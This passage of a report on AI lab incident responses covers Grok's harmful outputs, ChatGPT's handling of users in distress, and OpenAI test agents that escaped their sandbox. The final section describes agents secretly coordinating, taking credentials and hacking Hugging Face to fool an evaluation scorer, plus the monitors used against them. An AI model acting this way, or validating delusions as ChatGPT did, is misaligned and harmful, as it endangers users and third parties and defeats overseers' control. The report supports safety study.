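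Three months later Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed genocide of white South Africans. Asked about the Holocaust, it also doubted that Hitler's regime had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed that reply to the same modification, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This time xAI required a review of every prompt change, published the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promised constant monitoring to respond faster.

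The July failure tested all three measures. Publishing the prompts was useful, because journalists used them to report the "politically incorrect" line a day before the failure. But the old instructions entered through a code change, and xAI has not explained whether anyone reviewed it. Monitoring did not prevent the failure, which lasted 16 hours.

The image failure was larger and more harmful. For months, users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account make such images, and they spread on a much larger scale. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI published nothing for days. Grok wrote a widely shared "apology" at a user's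 request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. On 3 January X's safety account blamed the users who made such requests and threatened to suspend them, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

The company then restricted image generation to paying users, which meant fewer people could misuse the tool but did not change the tool itself. Later in January X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". Washington Post reporters found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app. xAI chose partial limits in January even though the harm was worse than in July, when it had disabled @grok on the day it noticed the problem.

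Commercial interest may explain some of the difference. Siddiqui and colleagues report that daily downloads of Grok rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. xAI also probably did not see the images as a malfunction. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that nudity was part of the design, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If that is true, there was no fault in the prompt or the code, and a real repair would have meant removing part of the product.

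### Did shallow repairs bring the repeats?

xAI may have kept failing because it treated symptoms. The strongest evidence is that in both February and May, someone inside the company changed the prompt without proper review, and the first repair did nothing to prevent the second change. The "MechaHitler" surname also links one failure directly to the next, since Grok 4 found a trace of the July failure that deleting posts on X could not remove.

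The rival explanation is that the causes were unrelated and xAI was repeatedly careless or unlucky. This fits the images much better, because they came from a new editing tool and permissive rules about what it could produce. Fixing Grok's text replies in July would not have prevented them, even if xAI had completely retrained the language model. The May and July failures fall somewhere between the two explanations. Both involved instructions that should not have reached the model, but the instructions arrived by different routes.

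A third possibility is that xAI's priorities produced both the shallow repairs and the new failures. A good deal of testimony supports this. Two people told the Washington Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images, and had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. One worker on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about the practice drew more than 27 million views, so xAI had six months' notice.

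Witnesses disagree about who resisted safety measures. A source told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Kim's complaint alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored him and called AI safety "useless". Kim has a legal interest in this version, and most of the other witnesses are anonymous former employees, so it remains unclear who was to blame. But the witnesses agree that people inside the companies raised problems before they became public and that managers didn't act on them.

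The clearest lesson from these five failures is that a quick fix is enough when it removes the actual cause, as deleting the old instructions did, but it doesn't protect against the next fault unless someone also investigates what allowed the first one. That investigation takes longer and needs people who aren't already busy with the next launch. Five failures at one company are too few to show how much shallow repairs matter in general.

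### A lab with few safety researchers to divert

xAI had very few such people. Its AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. Comparable teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December 2025, just before the wave of images. CNN also reported that the safety team lost several members in the preceding weeks. A team of two or three could hardly lose several members, so the two outlets may be counting different groups. According to Kim's complaint, most of the safety team left after September 2025.

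xAI's staff losses went well beyond safety. Nolan's (2026) *X-odus* reported that half of the founding team had left by February 2026, including Ba, who had led research and safety. Musk described some of the exits as a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". But a former employee told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. After the scandal over the images, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse and threats to children. The product staff who had worked on its image and video tool knew it best, but xAI laid off about 60 of them in November 2026, as The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported.

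No public source shows that a safety researcher worked on the July 2025 repair. xAI credits "technical staff" with the monitoring and does not identify who ran the ablations. Musk did some of the prompt work. The work as described required engineers who knew the @grok system and may not have required anyone else.

Kim's complaint, if accurate, does show what happened to one employee afterwards. Kim was an engineer and manager, not a safety researcher, when the posts appeared. Later in July Kim moved full-time to the safety team, continued the bias study and helped to collect data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons. The incident therefore seems to have drawn a person into safety research rather than diverted one from it. The gain was short-lived. Ba fired Kim on 15 September, in the week when Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their results. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that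 when New York City Council members asked about the dismissal in October 2026, a SpaceX official said she did not know about it. Whatever its reason, the dismissal disrupted this planned study, rather than the workload from the incident doing so.

A lab can have almost no displaced research on record simply because it planned so little, so a sparse record would not show that incidents had little effect on xAI's safety research. When one member spends a week on an incident, a team of three loses a third of its capacity for that week, while a team of 30 loses about 3%. If a small team stays out of the repair, as xAI's may have done, its research continues, but the repair lacks the people best placed to ask whether the model contributed. The company then protects research time but risks more incidents later.

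## From one repair to a standing programme: ChatGPT and users in distress

xAI had almost no safety researchers to call on. OpenAI had many more, and in 2025 some of them took on a problem that has had no clear end: how ChatGPT should respond to people who are losing touch with reality, thinking about suicide or growing dependent on the chatbot. The April rollback took about a day, but the work on distress was still growing in autumn 2026.

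### The first signs

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was how the new behaviour "got on our radar".

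OpenAI had no good way to tell how common such conversations were. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore relied on users to report them, and people experiencing delusions are unlikely to report such conversations as a fault.

Over 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports his finding that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) capable of detecting ChatGPT's excessive validation, but nobody had connected them to the rest of the safety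 process. Brooks also clearly reported the harm to OpenAI's support team, who replied with advice on personalisation settings. Fixing these failures required better operations more than new research.

OpenAI's researchers also already knew about the risk. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger said that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". After their study with MIT, safety researchers also suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that the idea lapsed until reports of severe cases revived it months later.

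### From the June presentation to the October update

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards employees approached him at lunch or wrote to him on Slack. Some described the experiences of relatives and friends, and offered to help. GPT-5, released in August, pushed back against delusional thinking.

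That same month the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. In March, Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide. It periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its final messages, gave him instructions. In October, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged.

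After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This made the technical problem larger, because a model that responds well when a user first mentions suicide may respond badly several hundred messages later.

On 2 September OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a plan for the next 120 days. The company promised parental controls within a month and a system that would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also said the work would continue well beyond the 120 days. Later that month OpenAI began testing the routing system, which chose a model separately for each message. Users objected to suddenly being switched to a different model, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had to explain the system in a public statement, reproduced in Willison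 (2025).

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise when users were in distress and to calm those conversations down. But many users already found GPT-5 cold. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Safety staff therefore had to protect vulnerable users in a product that was about to become warmer.

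### How OpenAI defined and trained for distress

OpenAI's main technical account, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), appeared on 27 October. It describes a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the risk, then keep measuring and adjusting. The last step has no end, which is one reason the repair became a programme.

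To define the problem, the team wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. It started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. That taxonomy also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions. OpenAI didn't start with depression because its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute form. The third taxonomy, on emotional reliance, distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model that interferes with relationships, obligations or well-being.

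Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal responses, rated different models' responses and advised on the general approach. OpenAI then used the taxonomies in post-training to teach the model how to respond. For example, when a user says they prefer talking to AI over people, the model should welcome the remark but encourage contact with others. When a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief.

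OpenAI also built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of the three areas. A separate set consisted of long conversations based on real situations. These tests are useful because OpenAI can run them before a release, and because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous conversations to show quickly whether a new model is better.

### Why a rate of 0.07% is hard to estimate

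OpenAI also estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, the first group has about 560,000 people and the other two have about 1.2 million each.

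Such estimates require a lot of data. Suppose the true rate is 0.07%, or 7 users in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain 7 cases on average, but most samples would contain anywhere from 2 to 12, giving estimates from 0.02% to 0.12%.

The standard error of an estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the sample size. When p is very small, the error relative to p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of cases. To come within 10% of the true rate 95% of the time, a team needs 1.96/√(np) to equal 0.1, which requires about 384 cases. At 7 cases per 10,000 users, the team would need a sample of about 549,000 users. If half of all users were affected, 384 users would be enough for the same precision.

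Labelling is the other difficulty. If 700 users in a sample of one million show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier might find 90% of them but also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 700 users with signs | 630 | 70 |
| 999,300 users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 |

Counting the flags would give a rate of 1.06%, 15 times the true one. The classifier finds 90% of the real cases (its recall), but only 6% of its flags are correct (its precision). Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unaffected users, there would still be 999 false flags, and the estimate would be more than double the true rate.

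People therefore have to check the flagged conversations. If each check took five minutes, 10,623 of them would take 885 hours, or about 22 working weeks for one person. The 70 missed cases are even harder to find, because they are only about one in 14,000 of the unflagged users. Whenever the team changes a definition, it has to repeat at least part of this work.

Heidecke's team analysed a statistical sample of conversations, but the October post gives neither the sample's size nor the classifiers' error rates. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives, that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably, and that future figures might not be comparable. The 0.07% is best read as a rough indication of scale. It does not show whether ChatGPT caused these symptoms, since some people would have had them without it.

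### How much the model improved

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that met the company's standards on the hard tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
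| Estimated reduction in substandard responses in real use, compared with the August version | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

For psychosis and mania, the automated tests show the largest improvement. The share of substandard responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the update with an older model than the automated tests did. But the automated tests also apply the taxonomies that OpenAI used in training, so the clinicians' ratings are a better check, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

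The update had few visible side effects. The addendum to the GPT-5 system card shows better scores in nearly every other category of prohibited content. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI does not say whether the distress training caused either change.

In October 2025, the child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, the lab's director, said GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, and in its own post it claimed over 95% reliability on a difficult set of such conversations.

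### The work continues in 2026

In an October 2025 interview with Platformer, Heidecke suggested that ChatGPT might in future make it easier for users in crisis to contact someone, and might use its memory of past conversations to understand why they were struggling. OpenAI introduced versions of both features in May 2026. An emergency had started this work, but by then much of it had become planned development.

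The first, Trusted Contact, lets adults choose someone whom OpenAI may notify if they discuss self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 May. In September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting up the feature could be difficult for someone in crisis.

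A week after that announcement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. A request that seems harmless today may look different if the same user talked about suicide yesterday. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to suspect a user without reason or miss a real danger.

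OpenAI also reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it started at 67% or less, well below the 95% reliability the company had claimed seven months earlier. The new test was therefore probably harder, or measured something different. A model that passes one test can fail a more realistic one, so better tests tend to create more repair work.

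The work also widened in scope. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a public test that more than 80 licensed experts had helped to develop. The test covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and support for other people, as well as emergencies. By then, the company's network of mental health advisers had grown from more than 170 people to more than 260.

Safeguards for teenagers became a large, separate project. Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and receive an alert if the child seems to be planning self-harm. OpenAI (2025) also planned a system to predict whether a user is under 18 and give younger users a more protected version of ChatGPT. The company told Fortune (2025) that the system would treat users as minors when it could not confidently determine their age.

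These safeguards brought new failures to investigate. On 8 October 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a breakdown in the parental alerts. More than a year after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI still urgently needed to repair the protections it had introduced since.

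Some of this permanent workload falls on people who are not researchers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Better detection would help these reviewers choose what to read, but it would also give them more cases to review.

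### Adler's criticism and OpenAI's answer

Adler thought the problems could be solved. After studying the Brooks conversation, he urged AI companies to staff their support teams properly, use the safety tools they already had, and encourage users to start new conversations before a long one went wrong. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, strengthened safeguards and added reminders to take breaks, with advice from mental health experts. The spokesperson did not address the unused classifiers or the support team's failures.

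Adler's second criticism was about evidence. In a New York Times opinion article on 28 October 2025 (republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*), he doubted Altman's assurance that the company had dealt with the mental health risks. He called the previous day's statistics a small step, but objected that they included no earlier figures to show whether things had improved. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler had also warned that companies are more likely to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

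The criticism is fair for the number of people in distress, which OpenAI reported for only one period, but less fair for the model's behaviour, because the company compared the October version with earlier ones. Still, improved responses don't show that fewer users came to harm. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, or committed to regular updates.

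The plan to allow erotic content prompted Adler's article. Altman had already replied to critics of the plan, saying it gave adults more freedom and did not weaken the mental health safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have directly answered Adler's later demand for regular figures. Its May 2026 post reported better test results but no new estimate of how many users were in distress. The company did publish its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026.

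### A diversion from safety research, or a new subject?

The public record here clearly shows safety researchers doing the work, unlike the accounts of the April rollback and of Grok. Model policy, a safety research group under Andrea Vallone, was one of the leading teams. According to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*, it led the work on the October report. Vallone wrote that she had spent the past year leading research on how models should respond to emotional over-reliance and early signs of mental distress, a question with "almost no established precedents".

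Vallone, a senior researcher, spent a year on this subject, which must have left the team less time for others. Before that, Vallone had contributed to GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models. Heidecke's wider responsibilities included model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the work on distress also took some of his attention from those. However, the sources contain no example of a project that either of them postponed, and no count of the researchers who moved from other work. Product teams built some of the new features, and the outside clinicians did work that OpenAI's researchers weren't qualified to do.

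It is reasonable to call this work a new subject rather than a diversion, because it produced definitions, tests and training methods, and deciding how a model should behave was already model policy's job. It was reactive mainly in its timing. OpenAI's researchers had known about the risk since 2020, but the company gave it high priority only after users had been harmed.

Someone who thinks safety researchers should concentrate on future, more powerful systems may still see this work as a loss. Adler's article suggests that a company that cannot manage harm to users' mental health, which is visible and measurable, is unlikely to manage a deceptive model that may hide what it is doing. This is a strong argument for doing the work, but it does not settle who should do it, because better customer support and working alerts are essential and need few alignment researchers.

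The work may also have contributed to the departure of Vallone, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, who left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team in January. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The newspaper's report, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), lists her among several people who left because the company was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that description and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. Vallone did not comment, so her own reasons are unknown.

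OpenAI planned to replace Vallone, and in the meantime her team reported directly to Heidecke. The Next Web reported that he left in July 2026, after the company merged its safety and research teams, and that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. No source links his departure to the distress work. But within about seven months the programme had lost the two people most closely associated with it, while the number of safeguards to maintain kept growing.

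## Investigating agents that left their test environment: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the break-in was not strictly a post-launch incident. This report includes it because the response is the best-documented case of a lab moving people and computing power away from planned work. The response drew in teams from across the company within days, whereas the work on users in distress grew over many months and fell mainly on a few teams.

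OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they exploited flaws in a shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. There they found login details that helped them get into Hugging Face's systems.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had at least three chances to act earlier, according to its 26 August technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and also noticed the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

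The third chance came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out the shared service. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They saw a security problem and fixed it. The team in May had seen agents that were supposed to work alone begin to cooperate. An alignment researcher would have been more likely to see the danger in that, and OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take alignment, safety, security and post-training specialists. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but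 in a companion post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have triggered" one.

The New York Times reported that staff had warned executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with Mark Chen, the chief research officer, cites this report.

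OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Still, looking into the message board in late May would have been a small reactive task for a few researchers. Almost eight weeks later, the same problem required what OpenAI called a "whole-of-company response".

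### From the alert to the technical report

The alert that finally started the investigation came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The agents OpenAI was investigating had carried out the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on 21 July.

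Containment took more than a week. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version still running. Security and infrastructure engineers did most of this work.

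Finding out why the agents had behaved this way was a research problem. OpenAI's investigators searched the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs, using AI monitors that they improved as they learned what to look for. They found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. They also found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that seemingly impossible tasks had driven much of the cheating.

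At least one safety researcher was closely involved. Eric Wallace, who works on alignment and safety research at OpenAI, presented the findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August with Michael Dalton, an infrastructure and security engineer, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). Three outside investigators also asked to meet the researchers working on the incident and spoke with nine of them in some depth. They thanked OpenAI's staff for finding time "during an unusually busy period". Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best evidence of who did the analysis. It shows researchers doing reactive work, but not how many of the nine normally did safety research or what they had put aside.

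The technical report appeared 38 days after the alert, but the investigation continued. The period it covered kept extending to earlier dates. The first disclosure, in July, covered only the recent break-in. The Black Hat talk traced the break-in's origins to 7 May, and the technical report lists a first file that agents wrote to the shared service on 20 April. At the end of September, OpenAI was reviewing logs of agent activity back to January 2026.

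More cases emerged during the investigation. The Australian government said OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. Chen said the known escapes all came from one cluster of tests in May and June, which used the same few models and flawed procedures. Someone still has to check the older logs, though they may contain few other escapes if Chen is right.

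Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million by early August, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The real total is unknown, and the estimate excludes salaries.

### What the outside inquiry required

OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike, a security company, which helped check the account of what the agents had done. On 29 July, OpenAI also agreed to an independent inquiry into the models' behaviour by two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Neither nonprofit took payment for the inquiry.

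The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they returned twice to fill gaps in the data and spent six days there in total. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

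The AI agents helping with the investigation wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators missed for a while, and they sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. AI made the inquiry possible in the time available, but the investigators had to spend much of that time checking its work.

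In the short run, an independent inquiry also adds work for the people who understand the incident best. While they were still investigating, OpenAI's researchers answered the inquiry's questions, assembled new sets of transcripts, and helped examine a further 18.8 million entries that turned out not to be messages. OpenAI also reviewed the text before publication and negotiated over redactions.

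The investigation also gave a better explanation of why the agents attacked. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers might stop an agent that is trying to steal them, but an agent trying to fool its scorer would still have a reason to attack. OpenAI's August post covers both motives, though it still describes looking up solutions online as a main cause.

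The inquiry had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates it would cover, and the parties agreed on seven questions. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including, according to OpenAI, for its own researchers. This was a sensible containment measure, but it ruled out, at least for a time, the kind of re-runs that Anthropic used in its own investigation.

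The inquiry also took up the time of safety researchers outside OpenAI, with up to 18 working days on site for the three of them, plus the writing. METR had already published a description of how such an investigation should work, so for its staff this was more like planned work at short notice than an interruption.

### What OpenAI moved, and what lost out

OpenAI announced its shifts of staff and computing power piecemeal. The main documents are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) adds details from the Black Hat talk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates of the autumn pause. In the table, "capabilities work" means research that aims to make models more powerful.

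| When | What OpenAI did | What lost out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case | Research of all kinds, including safety research | OpenAI, 18 August |
| From late July | Accepted strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" | Research of all kinds | OpenAI, 21 July |
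| Early August | Many teams put other work on hold to improve prevention, detection and response | Unspecified | The Decoder |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Capabilities work | OpenAI, 18 August |
| Until 28 August | Held back a large reinforcement learning run | Capabilities work | OpenAI, 1 September |
| August | Delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model | Capabilities and product work | OpenAI, 1 September |
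| August | Redirected staff to security, safety and alignment | Probably capabilities work | OpenAI, 26 August |
| By 30 September | Moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training towards safety work | Capabilities work | *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Mainly capabilities work, perhaps some safety evaluations | OpenAI, November |

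Most of these shifts were from capabilities work to safety and security. If incidents mainly took resources away from safety research, one would expect the opposite. OpenAI slowed its development of more powerful models to make room for much of the response, and it acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

Even during the August pause, smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and Chen said in September that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier.

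The break-in caused only part of the delay. On 6 August, after new tests of Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's own safety rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to delay it even without the attack.

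OpenAI has given somewhat different accounts of the connection. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The July stop to research runs came first, so it can clearly be attributed to the incident. The later delays had two causes, and public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

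The cause of the September pause is clearer. It followed another escape, in which a research model gained limited internet access, apparently the first such case since OpenAI introduced its preventive measures. The first fix had therefore not been enough, and staff had to repeat part of the response two months later. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access for its frontier training.

### What the extra computing power pays for

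Five to ten per cent of OpenAI's computing power is a large amount, but not all of it goes to research. Chen's figure includes monitoring, which is mostly part of day-to-day operations. This requires a second set of AI systems to monitor the first. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

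OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it watches. If the watched workloads took up a quarter of the company's total computing power, monitoring them would use 5% of the total, which is all of Chen's lower figure. The actual share is not public, so the extra computing power for new safety experiments could be very little or quite a lot.

OpenAI seems to be putting some resources into research. In August, it said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

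When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Safety researchers who share this duty will keep being interrupted, even in months without a serious incident.

### What happened to safety research

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads were still paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and that it was moving "safety and alignment workloads" first. This is the clearest sign that safety research lost time, because it means some safety experiments were probably still waiting four weeks after the company discovered the break-in. Researchers have to give an agent tools to study how it misuses them, and OpenAI had stopped the runs in which agents had tools.

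Moving these experiments to the front of the queue must have shortened the interruption. OpenAI did not say how many experiments there were or how long they waited. The September pause may have caused a second interruption, because it covered evaluations as well as training.

This loss differs from that in the earlier cases. A researcher whose experiments are on hold can still read, write or plan, and may even have more time to help with an investigation. But the results are delayed, and may never come if the experiment depends on a model the company no longer lets researchers use.

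Alignment research, however, gained staff and urgency. OpenAI sped up work on teaching models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. Many of the methods had been in development well before the incident, so the change was partly a reprioritisation of existing work, as with the sycophancy tests of 2025.

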